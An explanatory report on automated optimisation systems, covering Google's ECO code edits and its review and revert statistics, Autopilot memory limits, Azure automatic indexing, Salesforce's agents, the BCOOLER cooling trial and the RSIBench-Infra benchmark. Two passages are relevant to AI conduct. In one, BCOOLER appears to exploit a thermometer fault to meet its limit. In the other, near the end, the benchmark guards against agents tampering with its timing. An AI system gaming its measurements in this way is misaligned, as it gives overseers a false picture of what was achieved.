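A pattern can be hard to fix even when there are many past examples of it. The database has 91,525 examples of programs that keep data sorted unnecessarily, compared with 331 for Vector. But early language models did badly on this pattern because they had to judge whether any other part of the program relied on the order.

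### Which functions are worth changing

Running a language model over the whole repository would cost too much and produce too many false alarms. ECO therefore starts with Google-Wide Profiling, a service that regularly samples the programs running across the fleet. Each sample records the function a program was executing and the chain of calls that led to it.

The raw samples are misleading because programs spend much of their time in shared library routines that experts have already optimised. ECO attributes that time to the application code that used the routines, which sits higher in the call tree (the diagram of which function calls which). It also adds a function's time to its caller's if the function's branch of the tree takes less than 0.1% of the program's processor cycles.

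In an invented example, a function called BuildReport and everything it calls take 4% of a program's cycles. Three-quarters of that time goes on a library routine that adds items to a list, and a small function called FormatRow takes 0.05% of the program's cycles. ECO removes both from the tree and counts their cycles as part of BuildReport, which becomes the target. An upper limit of 25% stops cycles from accumulating all the way up to the program's main function, which accounts for 100% of them but doesn't show what to fix.

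More than 10 million candidate functions remain after this pruning. Fixing one may save very little, so ECO's gains depend on making many fixes in programs that run on many machines.

### Finding the same fault elsewhere

Two functions can contain the same fault without looking alike, so a text search misses many cases. ECO uses a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar code gets similar numbers. Given an example of a fault, ECO retrieves the 500 functions with the most similar embeddings. It can then rank them by their wording, the types of data they use, and their loops and branches.

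The team tested this on 1,803 functions, 63 of which had known faults. They scored the first five results of each search from 0 to 1. A method that only counted words scored 0.03, and embeddings from a model trained on code scored 0.19. In the March 2025 version of *ECO*, searching with a past edit instead of a whole function raised the score to 0.54, probably because a function contains a lot of code unrelated to its fault. The search still returned many false matches, and the team found the plausible ones the most troublesome.

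### One added line

One of ECO's edits improved a function that reads records from a file and adds them to a vector, which is a list that can grow. The edit added one line before the loop:

```
result.reserve(reader->NumRecords());
```

Without this line, the vector starts with little or no space. Whenever it fills up, the program allocates a larger block of memory and moves the existing items into it. If the vector starts with room for one item and doubles each time it fills, a list of 1,000 records takes 11 allocations and 1,023 moves. With the line, the program allocates the space once and moves nothing.

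To write this line, the model had to infer that the file reader could report its number of records and that the loop would rarely stop early. Clang-Tidy, a widely used rule-based checker, can suggest reserving space, but only when the loop contains a single statement. The revised *ECO* compares the two tools on six common forms of the problem and finds that Clang-Tidy could fix one and ECO could fix all six. The comparison is good evidence that fixed rules have gaps, but it doesn't measure how often those gaps matter, because the team chose the six forms.

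Another published edit is less convincing. The function compares two lists of numbers and records up to three errors, and ECO added a line that reserves space for three. This helps if errors are common. But if most comparisons find no errors, the old code usually allocated no memory for the error list, while the new code allocates some every time. One of ECO's prompts includes an instruction not to reserve space for just a few items.

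### Fast, slow and broken edits

The team also measured the model's edits on three small test programs, one for each category, using four styles of prompt and sampling five edits for each. An expert's edits gave speed-ups of 3.59× for Copy, 1.22× for Map and 1.82× for Vector. The model's median speed-up ranged from 0.99× to 1.22×, depending on the program and the prompt.

The worst edits had a speed-up of 0.03, meaning the program took roughly 30 times as long as before. Such an edit might well pass ordinary tests, because most tests check a program's output rather than its speed.

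Google can't usually try several versions of an edit in production, so it needs a way to choose one beforehand. Picking the edit that changed the original code least avoided all the severe slowdowns and gave speed-ups between 0.99 and 1.26. It also ruled out the best result, an edit to the Copy program with a speed-up of 5.90, well above the expert's. For a system that makes thousands of changes, giving up an occasional large gain to avoid a 30-fold slowdown seems worthwhile.

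Another test used 48 past improvements from Google's real code, which the model had not seen in training. Engineers scored each of the model's edits 1 if it was valid and improved performance, 0.5 if it partly did so, and 0 if it did not. Edits averaged 0.53 with the best style of prompt and 0.34 with the worst. Most of ECO's reliability must therefore come from the steps after the model writes an edit.

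### Tests, self-review and the code owner

ECO runs every test in the repository that a change could affect. If the code fails to compile or a test fails, automatic tools repair simple errors and the language model tries to repair harder ones. If these repairs don't work, ECO abandons the edit. In one rejected edit, the model changed a function to accept a different type of text but didn't add the files that define the type.

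The model then reviews its own work against a checklist. For Vector edits, the checklist covers whether the reserved amount is appropriate and whether the program adds items only under certain conditions. In one example, the code reserved space for every name on a list even though some names might have no matching entry. The model wrote that this was "a reasonable optimization" but failed the edit because nobody could know the exact size in advance. Applied strictly, the checklist would probably also rule out the file-reading edit, since that function adds each record inside a conditional block. Google may apply the checklist more flexibly than the example suggests, or may have introduced it after that edit.

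Surviving changes go to the code owners, the engineers who must approve any change to that part of the code. A tool called Rosie identifies the owners and asks them for a review. The revised *ECO* describes this workload as accepted at Google, where engineers are used to company-wide changes. One such change was the move to a second type of processor, and Google Cloud describes an analysis of 38,156 commits from that project. But *ECO* also warns that too many poor suggestions would put an "unsustainable cognitive load" on reviewers.

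After release, the team uses the profiler to look for changes in resource use. Google's services receive new code at different times, so the team compares how far each commit has spread with the change in resource use. Other changes in the same release could still affect the result. Alerts on performance-sensitive functions warn the team of regressions.

### What happened to 10,415 changes

*ECO* reports the outcome of every commit that the system generated for the three categories:

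| Outcome | Copy | Map | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without discussion | 40.0% | 4.9% | 40.9% |
| Accepted after discussion | 6.6% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Rejected by reviewers | 35.8% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| Rejected in validation | 16.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Released and later reverted | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Other | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Commits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |

Google released about 46% of these changes. The rejection rates in the table understate how often reviewers rejected the changes they saw, because validation had already removed many of them. Excluding the "other" cases, reviewers rejected 29% of the Vector changes that had passed the automatic checks, 43% of the Copy changes and 75% of the Map changes.

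Some reviewers rejected edits because they judged that the change would not improve performance, but others objected to the style or preferred to leave working code alone, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the edit was wrong. Discussion before reviewers accepted an edit was also often unrelated to efficiency.

The changes that reviewers accepted without discussion are harder to interpret. A four-line edit may need no discussion, or the reviewer may have barely looked at it, but the high rejection rates suggest that reviewers were not approving everything automatically. Those rates also support ECO's case for human approval better than its low revert rate does, because reviewers stopped more changes than the automatic checks did in all three categories.

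### Two reverts out of 220

The figure that Google highlights is that more than 99.5% of submitted commits did not have to be reversed. The revert rates in the table look even better, at 0.16% or less, but they are shares of all the commits that ECO generated. A change that never reached production could not have caused trouble there, so the fairer comparison is with the changes that Google submitted:

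| | Copy | Map | Vector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted, including those later reverted | 2,315 | 220 | 2,300 | 4,835 |
| Reverted | 8 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Reverts as a share of generated commits | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| Reverts as a share of submitted commits | 0.35% | 0.91% | 0.22% | 0.31% |

The counts are the published percentages multiplied by the number of commits generated. The combined rate of 0.31% agrees with Google's claim of less than 0.5%, but the rate for Map rises from 0.14% to nearly 1% because Google submitted so few of these changes.

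Two reverts are too few to establish that Map changes are riskier. With 2 reverts out of 220 changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. If Map changes were as risky as the other two kinds, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance of seeing two or more reverts. It is reasonable to conclude that the overall rate is low and that nobody outside Google can say much about the rate for Map alone.

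The 99.5% of changes that weren't reverted could also include edits that made no difference to performance, or that slowed it too little for anyone to notice. The total savings are better evidence that the changes helped on the whole.

### How a small edit goes wrong

ECO's faulty edits involve control flow, pointer stability and corner cases. Control flow is the order in which a program runs its steps and the conditions under which it runs them. One of Google's examples, written in C++, counts clicks and views for each language, and looks up the language's entry separately in each case. An edit could do the lookup once, before checking what kind of activity occurred. But this kind of lookup creates an entry if none exists, so the program would create entries for languages that had no clicks or views, which could alter a later report.

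A table has pointer stability if its entries stay at the same place in memory. Edited code can avoid repeated lookups by saving a reference to an entry's location. But some tables move their entries when they grow, and the saved reference then points to memory that no longer holds the entry. A test with a small table might never trigger the move, so the bug could go unnoticed until the program handles real data.

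Corner cases are unusual inputs for which the old and new code behave differently. In one published edit, ECO replaced several lookups with a single step that adds 1 to a count and treats the entry as new if the result is 1. This works only if new counts start at 0 and no existing count is 0, because an existing count of 0 would also become 1 and look new. Whether an existing count can be 0 depends on code outside the edited function, so this sort of error is hard for either a model or a reviewer to detect.

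### A reviewer's suggestion

One of the reverts began with a human reviewer's advice. ECO had proposed removing unnecessary lookups from a table of handlers, which are objects that the program creates once and then reuses. The reviewer suggested a different C++ function, try_emplace, which adds an entry only if the table doesn't already have one, and the revised edit used it.

The program built a new handler for every call to try_emplace, even when the table already had one and the new one would be thrown away immediately. For example, a program that made a million calls for 100 different handlers (invented numbers) would build a million handlers instead of 100. This sharply increased processor use, and Google had to revert the change. According to the revised *ECO*, the original edit did not contain the regression.

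The suggestion was reasonable, since try_emplace often saves work. The change would probably have passed any test of the program's answers, because the discarded handlers didn't affect them. It also appears to belong to the Map category, which would make it one of only two Map reverts. That makes the nearly 1% revert rate even weaker evidence about the quality of the model's own edits.

Reviewers still stopped thousands of changes, some of which would presumably have caused problems. The case supports a narrower rule, that a change edited by a person needs the same performance checks as one written by a machine. Here, monitoring detected the mistake only after release, when it had already affected the fleet.

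### How much computing ECO saved

Google measures ECO's savings in normalised cores. A core is one of the processing units in a computer chip, and some cores carry out more instructions per second than others. Google uses this rate to convert every saving into an equivalent number of cores of one standard type. If a newer core carried out 1.5 times as many instructions per second as the standard one, freeing two newer cores would count as saving three normalised cores.

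The savings differ greatly by category:

| | Copy | Map | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised cores saved | 331,000 | 125,000 | 618,000 |
| Average per change kept in production | about 140 | about 570 | about 270 |
| Average per change that reviewers decided on | about 80 | about 140 | about 190 |

Reviewers accepted Map changes least often, but the few they accepted saved so much computing that each Map review still saved more, on average, than each Copy review. A handful of edits to very busy functions could account for much of the total saving.

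Savings from the three categories add up to about 1.07 million normalised cores. The March 2025 version of *ECO* reports savings of over 2 million from all categories in a year, or over 500,000 per quarter, which is consistent with that sum. But the revised *ECO* reports only "several hundred thousand" for what seem to be the same 6,400 commits, and does not explain how its total can be smaller than the savings from three categories.

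Google may have restated the quarterly figure without the words "per quarter", since half a million could be described as "several hundred thousand", or it may have adopted a more cautious method. Until Google explains the difference, the lower figure is safer to quote.

Even that figure is large. *Propeller*, a Google paper about rearranging compiled programs to run faster, mentions tens of millions of cores running code that its tool had optimised. If that means at least 20 million, a saving of 500,000 would be at most 2.5% of the total. The comparison is very rough, because the *Propeller* figure counts actual cores and the saving is in normalised ones.

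The revised *ECO* describes the cost of running the language model as negligible compared with the savings, which is easy to believe. If each of the 10,415 generated commits cost $100 in model fees, including failed attempts (an invented and probably very high figure), the total would be about $1 million. If the savings were 500,000 normalised cores, this would be $2 per core, far less than a core costs to buy or rent.

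Reviewers' time may well cost more than the model. Reviewers made decisions on about 8,200 of the changes, which at an assumed 15 minutes each would take about 2,050 hours, or roughly one engineer's working year. This cost is still small compared with the savings, but unlike the model's fees, it falls on teams across the company that didn't choose to run ECO.

### An old model and harder targets

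The published evaluation used Gemini Pro 1.0, a 2023 model that Google had trained further on its own code. Google has since moved ECO to newer models but kept the original for the evaluation so the results would be consistent. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would achieve on the same code. A newer model would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes that caused changes to fail validation.

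ECO has already fixed many of the simple faults, and the remaining opportunities tend to need more complicated changes. One example is moving groups of objects into a shared block of memory, called an arena, so that the program can free them all at once. This can require edits to more than five files. It is also unsafe if another part of the program still needs one of the objects after the arena is freed, and code that is safe to change can look almost identical to code that isn't.

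Google reports more false matches when it searches for these targets and has begun using language-model agents to reject those matches before ECO writes an edit. Better models raise the rate at which reviewers accept ECO's changes, while harder targets lower it, so the 2025 table doesn't show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

At least one of ECO's edits is public. It removes a repeated lookup from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, whose maintainers accepted the change. The revised *ECO* also argues that other companies could build a similar system from open tools, and that the main obstacles would probably be organisational. A smaller company would have fewer past fixes to learn from and, with fewer machines, would gain less from each reviewed change, so it would need to be more selective about which changes it asked people to review.

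## Controllers that adjust running systems

Unlike ECO, a controller changes settings while the service runs, too often for a person to approve each change. Its safety depends mostly on limits that people set in advance and on an older, simpler system that can take over. Its benefit is also harder to measure, because demand, weather and equipment keep changing.

### Memory limits at Google

Anyone who runs a job on Borg, Google's scheduler, has to state how much memory and processor time each copy of the program may use. Borg kills any copy that exceeds a hard memory limit, but it kills one that exceeds a soft limit only when the whole machine is running short of memory. Asking for too little can cause failures that users notice, so people ask for too much, and engineers call the unused part slack.

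*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller of the same name that sets these limits automatically. The controller receives each job's processor and memory use, summarised every five minutes, and can change the limits on each copy or the number of copies. It is designed to reduce slack without causing out-of-memory failures. Job owners can put upper and lower bounds on the limits or go back to setting them by hand.

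Autopilot has two methods for choosing a memory limit. The simpler one uses a moving window of recent memory use, in which a reading's weight halves every 48 hours. The limit starts near the 98th percentile of use for most large jobs, which can tolerate occasionally losing a copy, and at the recent peak for small jobs. Autopilot then adds a margin of 10–15% and applies the highest recommendation from the past hour, so limits rise quickly when demand grows and fall slowly afterwards.

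The other method, which uses machine learning, starts from the cost of getting the limit wrong. For each possible limit, Autopilot counts the recent readings above it (overruns) and below it (underruns), multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results. Suppose that a job's last 100 readings were 50 at 4 GB, 48 at 6 GB and 2 at 10 GB, and that each underrun costs 1 (all invented numbers):

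| Limit | Overruns | Underruns | Total if an overrun costs 10 | Total if an overrun costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 50 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 6 GB | 2 | 50 | 70 | 110 |
| 10 GB | 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The best limit is 6 GB if the penalty for an overrun is 10, and 10 GB if the penalty is 30. The weights therefore set the trade-off between efficiency and safety, and Google's engineers tune them on recorded usage from representative jobs. The full formula also discounts older readings and penalises every change of limit, because a copy with a higher limit may no longer fit on its machine, and Borg then has to move something.

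Autopilot runs many versions of this calculation, each with its own discount rate and safety margin. For each job, it uses the version that would have performed best on that job's history. It doesn't need risky trials, because it can calculate from a job's memory use how any other limit would have performed. The exception is a job that ran out of memory, since nobody can tell how much more it would have used.

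### Less slack and fewer failures

Google compared 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each way of setting the limit, over one month:

| | Manual, hard limit | Manual, soft limit | Autopilot, moving window | Autopilot, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slack | 60% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Out-of-memory kills per copy per day | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Job-days with serious failures | 807 | 994 | 131 | 98 |

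A job-day is one job running for one day, so each group had about 150,000 of them. Google counted a failure as serious if at least five of a job's copies ran out of memory on the same day, or at least a seventh of all its copies if that was more.

The main result is that slack fell from 46% to 23%. A job that uses 100 GB would reserve about 130 GB instead of 185 GB, which is 30% less. The comparison understates the gain in one respect, because most manual jobs have hard limits, and those had 60% slack.

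The machine-learning method caused more kills than the moving window but fewer serious failures. Google intended this, because a job with many copies can lose one without users noticing. Autopilot may therefore set a tight limit that saves memory but occasionally gets a copy killed.

However, the two halves of the table may not contain similar jobs. An owner might have kept manual limits because Autopilot had handled the job badly. Google ran randomised tests on small groups of jobs, but couldn't run them on the scale it wanted because moving a large production job needs its owner's consent. It therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and their unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162.

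Each of these jobs is compared with itself before and after the switch to Autopilot, and nothing else seems likely to have cut slack so sharply in one month. The evidence on reliability is less clear. Job-days with an out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48, but almost all of the jobs had hard limits before, and Autopilot switches its jobs to soft limits, which alone would prevent some kills. The sample also leaves out jobs whose migration failed, although Google reports that most migrations succeeded.

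### How job owners came to accept Autopilot

Google had to persuade thousands of engineers to give up control of a limit that could bring down their service. Google's standard monitoring page showed the limit Autopilot would have set for every job, including jobs that didn't use it. Owners could watch how the proposed limit responded to a busy Monday or a new release for weeks before handing over control.

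Google tested each new algorithm on recorded data first, then ran it alongside the production system and logged its recommendations without applying them. Engineers examined the jobs for which it did worst and found bugs that did not show up in the averages. The algorithm then controlled a small share of users' jobs in one cluster. If it failed, other clusters could take over the traffic. Google then extended it to the fleet one cluster at a time.

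Once engineers trusted these results, Google turned Autopilot on for all new jobs and for existing jobs that needed no more than about ten machines' worth of resources. Google notified owners and let them opt out, and few objected. Some large services already had their own scaling formulas, refined over years, so Google let them keep the formula and use Autopilot only to apply its output. Within three months, such formulas managed 13% of the fleet's resources. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot used 48% of the fleet's resources.

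The saving in engineers' time was modest by comparison. Owners of 10,000 jobs with manual limits changed those limits only 334 times in a month, which at half an hour per change is about one person's working month. They probably should have changed them far more often. One service had about 2,000 out-of-memory failures a day because its load varied between clusters, and these almost disappeared after it switched from manual limits.

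Tighter limits can also make faults harder to diagnose. When one team's job kept running out of memory, they blamed Autopilot and took weeks to find the real cause, a rare bug in their own program that wrote to the wrong part of memory.

These figures describe Autopilot in 2020. Its moving-window method directly inspired a similar controller in Kubernetes, the widely used open-source scheduler. Google has also deployed controllers that reduce the same waste by overcommitting machines, which means promising jobs more capacity than a machine has and relying on them not to peak together. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that predicts each machine's peak use to decide how much to promise. On machines running Google's internal production work, this raised usable processor capacity by 10–16% compared with no overcommitment. The figure doesn't show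 how much better prediction is than a simple fixed allowance.

### Indexes in Microsoft's databases

A database index is a sorted copy of selected columns that helps the database find rows without reading the whole table. Indexes speed up reading but slow down writing, because the database has to update every relevant index whenever a row changes. Choosing good indexes is difficult even for experts.

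Software can recommend indexes using the database's estimates of how much each one would help, but these estimates are unreliable. Ding, Das and colleagues (2019) report in *AI Meets AI* that a significant fraction of the indexes estimated to speed up a query slow it down once built. Microsoft's cloud database service, Azure SQL Database, therefore builds the index on the live database, measures the effect, and removes the index if performance gets worse.

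Das, Grbic and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, report that the service recommends indexes for every database it hosts and builds them automatically for a large fraction. They credit the service with significantly improving the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases, but a customer can't tell from that count how large an improvement to expect.

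The service is still running. Microsoft's documentation, as of May 2026, describes three kinds of change that it can make. It can create an index, drop one that is a duplicate or has gone unused for 90 days, or make a query go back to an earlier execution plan (the sequence of steps for answering it) when a newer plan is slower. Several guardrails apply:

- It starts work only when the database is quiet.
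- It won't recommend an index that would take the database above 90% of its maximum size, or one for a table larger than 10 GB.
- It never drops an index that enforces uniqueness, such as a rule that no two customers share an account number.

After a change, the service monitors the affected queries for 30 minutes to 72 hours, with longer periods for queries that run less often. If performance gets worse, it reverses the change immediately. It also removes indexes that bring no significant benefit. The safeguards don't stop an index build once it has started, even if the database unexpectedly becomes busy.

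An administrator who copies a recommended command and runs it by hand has less protection than the automatic system, because the service neither checks the result nor reverses it. According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), pressing the "Apply" button on Azure's website does trigger the check, so an administrator who wants to approve each index can still have it tested.

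### An index that doubled the cost of writing

Virtual-DBA, a database consultancy, describes how the service built an index and then removed it. With the index in place, the affected queries used 108% more resources, and the database's total workload rose by 3.89%. If nothing else changed, those queries had made up about 3.6% of the workload beforehand (3.89% ÷ 1.08).

The cause was a frequent operation that loaded many rows at once and now also had to update the new index. Microsoft's validation report didn't name the query, so the consultants had to find it in the database's own records. The rollback worked as intended, but the report would have been little help to anyone deciding whether to try a similar index again.

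The service's check can also be wrong. It compares a database's performance before and after a change, so a quiet weekend could make a useless index look helpful. It could also miss a monthly billing job that slows down after the check has ended. These errors are probably tolerable for one index, which an administrator can drop later, but they make it harder to add up the service's total benefit.

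By default, Microsoft's Azure SQL Database restores earlier execution plans automatically, but it creates or drops indexes only if the customer turns this on. The difference seems reasonable, because returning to a plan that has already worked is safer than adding a new index. In the version for Fabric, Microsoft's data-analysis platform, index creation is on by default.

### A solver for Salesforce's settings

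Like Google, Salesforce reserved more computing capacity than it used. *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, a June 2026 post by Sharma and Hegde on the company's engineering blog, reports that 86% of its containers (isolated programs, similar to Borg's copies) used less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested. About half of the company's reserved capacity was idle.

Autopilot can send a new limit straight to Borg. At Salesforce, a service could have processor settings in several files, with regional exceptions that overrode them. Even experienced engineers struggled to tell which value applied. The company wanted language models to find the right setting and write the change.

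Salesforce's first version gave a model the code repository, usage data and instructions. It did well on simple repositories, but each unfamiliar layout needed another instruction, and the prompt grew without becoming much more reliable. Salesforce then divided the work between several agents. Given the same repository, data and objective, they could still produce different plans on each run. Using newer models and adding agents to review the output didn't solve this.

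Salesforce now uses the models only for tasks that need interpretation. One agent reads the repository and lists the settings and which of them take priority. A conventional solver then calculates the plan using integer linear programming, which finds the best combination of whole-number choices under fixed constraints. Here, the choices concern the layers of configuration, and the solver balances wasted processor capacity against the complexity of the settings. Another agent then turns the plan into a pull request.

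Suppose a service runs in three regions and needs 2, 2 and 4 cores (invented numbers). A single setting of 4 cores wastes 4 cores in total. A default of 2 with an exception for the third region wastes none, but somebody has to maintain the exception. The solver adds the exception if engineers decide it is as bad as wasting 1 core, and keeps the single setting if they decide it is as bad as wasting 5. It gives the same answer every time, and an engineer who dislikes the answer can change the penalty for an exception instead of rewording a prompt.

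A consistent solver can still produce a wrong plan. If the first agent misses a regional exception, the solver will calculate the best plan for the wrong settings. Salesforce then runs builds, validation scripts and other automatic checks, which should catch a broken file but may not detect that a valid number is too low for next month's traffic.

The post mentions potential savings worth millions of dollars but none that the company has achieved, so it can't show that the agent saved money. It also gives no failure rate before or after the redesign and doesn't identify who approves the pull requests. It is useful evidence about how to divide the work, and the same lesson may apply to other systems that use a language model for arithmetic.

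### Cooling a building

Operators at Google's data centres carried out cooling advice from software by hand in 2016, before the software took direct control within guardrails in 2018. The fullest technical account of this kind of controller is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later trial of a system called BCOOLER in two commercial facilities. DeepMind and Google ran the trial with Trane, which supplies building controls. BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning, learning from the results of earlier actions which ones work. Its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

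Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Chillers move heat from this water to a second loop, and cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. If the towers work harder, the second loop gets colder and the chillers need less power. The best balance depends on the weather, cooling demand and the number of machines running. Plants normally follow fixed rules, which engineers keep simple because nobody can work out the ideal settings for every condition.

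Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its objective is to minimise the plant's energy use. It chooses as follows:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed limits on what it may do. At these sites there were 59 such limits.
2. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data but from different starting points, predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that must stay within bounds.
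3. It discards any combination that might break a bound. To be cautious, it adds the spread of the ten predictions to their average.
4. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread. One time in 20, it tries a promising but less certain combination, in order to learn.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the ten networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The cautious estimate is 45.1°F, so BCOOLER discards the combination. If the networks agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.2°F, the estimate would be 44.8°F and BCOOLER would keep the combination.

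*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it could be predictive control, which forecasts the effect of each action and picks the best. The difference between the two methods is small in practice. BCOOLER also predicts only 15 minutes ahead and picks the best option, but it retrains every day on the results of its own choices.

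### Who can take back control

At both sites, the fixed rules controlled the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator turned a switch. The building's control system also checked each BCOOLER instruction for safety and could change it before passing it on.

Control automatically returned to the fixed rules if BCOOLER broke a bound by more than an agreed amount or couldn't find an acceptable action. DeepMind, Google and Trane could also turn BCOOLER off at any time if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn it back on by hand. This matters because a controller that could restart itself might go straight back to the behaviour that had worried people.

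Writing down the constraints was surprisingly difficult. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but had never needed to list every such situation in advance. Some of the constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prevented it from taking actions that the fixed-rule controller took routinely. The team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to correct them.

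The team also wrote ordinary rules to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned model. Chillers shouldn't turn on or off more than once every two hours, and the model can't plan for that because it predicts only 15 minutes ahead.

A more serious problem was that the fixed rules had rarely varied some settings in the training data, so the networks learned to predict energy use almost entirely from weather and demand. Their predictions were accurate but hardly changed when the settings did, which made them useless for choosing settings. Engineers wrote tests to catch this. For example, the data showed that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low and less when it is high, so a model that predicted no difference would fail. The team eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own decisions, discarding about ten times as much data from the fixed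 rules.

One of BCOOLER's discoveries shows why people need to check how a controller saves energy. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, whose reading was subject to the 45°F limit. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, so the main thermometer showed 45°F and the chiller used less power. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, which is correct if the main thermometer was accurate, but if the chiller's was accurate instead, the water was 2°F too warm and BCOOLER was exploiting a fault in the main thermometer.

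### Nine and thirteen per cent

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the fixed rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The sites were a university campus and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER stayed within its bounds about as often as the fixed rules did. Trane had tuned those rules beforehand, so the energy saving might well be larger against a typical neglected plant.

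The percentages apply only to the cooling plant. If the plant used a fifth of a building's electricity (a hypothetical share), a 9% saving would cut the building's total by 1.8%. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low demand than in hot weather at high demand, when the equipment runs close to full capacity and the controller has few options. Each trial lasted three months, mostly in a mild season, so the figures may overstate the saving in a place with a long, hot summer.

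Setting up each site also took work. The team found that no standard algorithm worked without substantial changes, which required advice from cooling experts. The second site was easier because the team had a checklist of data faults from the first. Even so, in 2026 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still based its case for learned commercial cooling on these two trials, which it describes as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

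### Why the controllers took turns

A simple before-and-after comparison would have been almost useless for these buildings because their power use depends on the weather. In an invented example, the fixed rules use 200 kW in hot weather and 100 kW in cool weather, while the new controller uses 190 kW and 85 kW. If the fixed rules run in August and the controller in October, power use falls from 200 kW to 85 kW, an apparent saving of 57.5%. The real saving is 5% in hot weather and 15% in cool weather.

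Chillers also become less efficient over months as dirt and mineral deposits build up, and cleaning restores the lost efficiency at once. If a technician cleans the chillers in the week that the new controller starts, the controller's measured gain in a before-and-after comparison will include the effect of the cleaning.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by alternating the two controllers every day, so both ran in similar weather and with equally dirty chillers. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded the first two hours after each change, because the building was still responding to the previous controller. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and demand, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in those conditions.

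This last step can affect the result. In the invented example, if half the hours are hot and half are cool, averaging the percentages gives a saving of 10%, but average power falls by only 8.3%, from 150 kW to 137.5 kW. Averaging percentages by time gives too much weight to cool hours, when the plant uses less energy and BCOOLER saves a larger share of it. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts, so their headline figures could slightly overstate the energy saved.

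Random assignment would further improve the trial. An operator could divide it into pairs of days and toss a coin to decide which controller runs first in each pair. Nobody could then schedule maintenance or a large event to suit one controller, and the operator could calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a saving as large as the one observed. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible schedules. If the controllers were equally good, the chance that the schedule used would show a larger saving than all the others is 1 in 1,024. Luo and colleagues report their savings without a margin of error, which this method would have supplied.

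Neither design removes every problem. If one controller chills the building heavily late in the evening, the other may benefit well beyond the two discarded hours. BCOOLER also retrained every day and received software fixes during the trial, so the final percentage averages many slightly different controllers. Its savings grew over time, but the weather was also getting cooler. The trial was too short to determine whether the weather explained the growth, or to test which of BCOOLER's many safeguards and adjustments had helped.

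Taking turns suits a cooling plant because settings take effect within minutes and are easy to reverse. It suits databases less well, since building and dropping an index every day would slow the system. In a computing fleet, it is usually easier to assign jobs to different controllers at random, as Google did on a small scale with Autopilot. Jobs share machines, though, so memory freed by one controller may also help jobs under the other and make the difference between the controllers look smaller than it is.

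### When operators choose from a list

Electricity grids have no duplicate on which to test changes, and a mistake can spread quickly, so a tool that advises operators is easier to accept there than one that acts alone. GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, computes possible actions, and control-room operators decide which to take. It therefore has roughly the same authority as Google's cooling system had in 2016.

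The benefit of a tool that lists options for operators depends on how they use the list as well as on the quality of the options. Even an excellent list has no benefit if operators ignore it, and an operator who picks the first option might have thought of it anyway. A simulation can show that the options would relieve an overloaded line, but measuring the gain in live use requires estimating what would have happened without the list.

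A grid operator could better measure how much the list helps by asking staff to record their own plan before they see it, then estimating the cost of both plans. It could also show the list only on randomly chosen days, if it judged this safe. Overloads don't occur every day, so either test would probably need to run much longer than the three months that were enough for a chiller plant.

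## Controlled tests of optimising agents

Companies choose which of their results to publish, so readers mostly see the successes. Researchers who run a benchmark set the starting code, hardware and time limit in advance, give every system the same tasks, and count the failures. Most of the systems they test are coding agents, like those Microsoft's Darwin uses.

### Training and serving AI models

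*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the benchmark closest to production infrastructure. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent has eight hours to speed up a system that runs a trained AI model (inference, 16 tasks) or trains one (four tasks). The largest task involves Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 32 graphics processors.

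Each task starts from a working system, set up according to the official instructions for a widely used engine, the software that runs the model. The agent may change almost anything, from launch settings to individual processor instructions, but the system must keep the same model weights and do the same work. For Kimi K3, that work is a replay of 894 requests from recorded agent sessions, and the test measures how much text the system produces in an hour.

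An agent with this much freedom could also tamper with the stopwatch, so the scoring runs separately from the agent's code:

1. The agent edits and tests its own copy of the system, then packs its changes into one file.
2. A second job starts from a clean copy of the original system and applies that file.
3. A third job, which never loads the file, sends requests to the modified system, times the responses and checks their quality.

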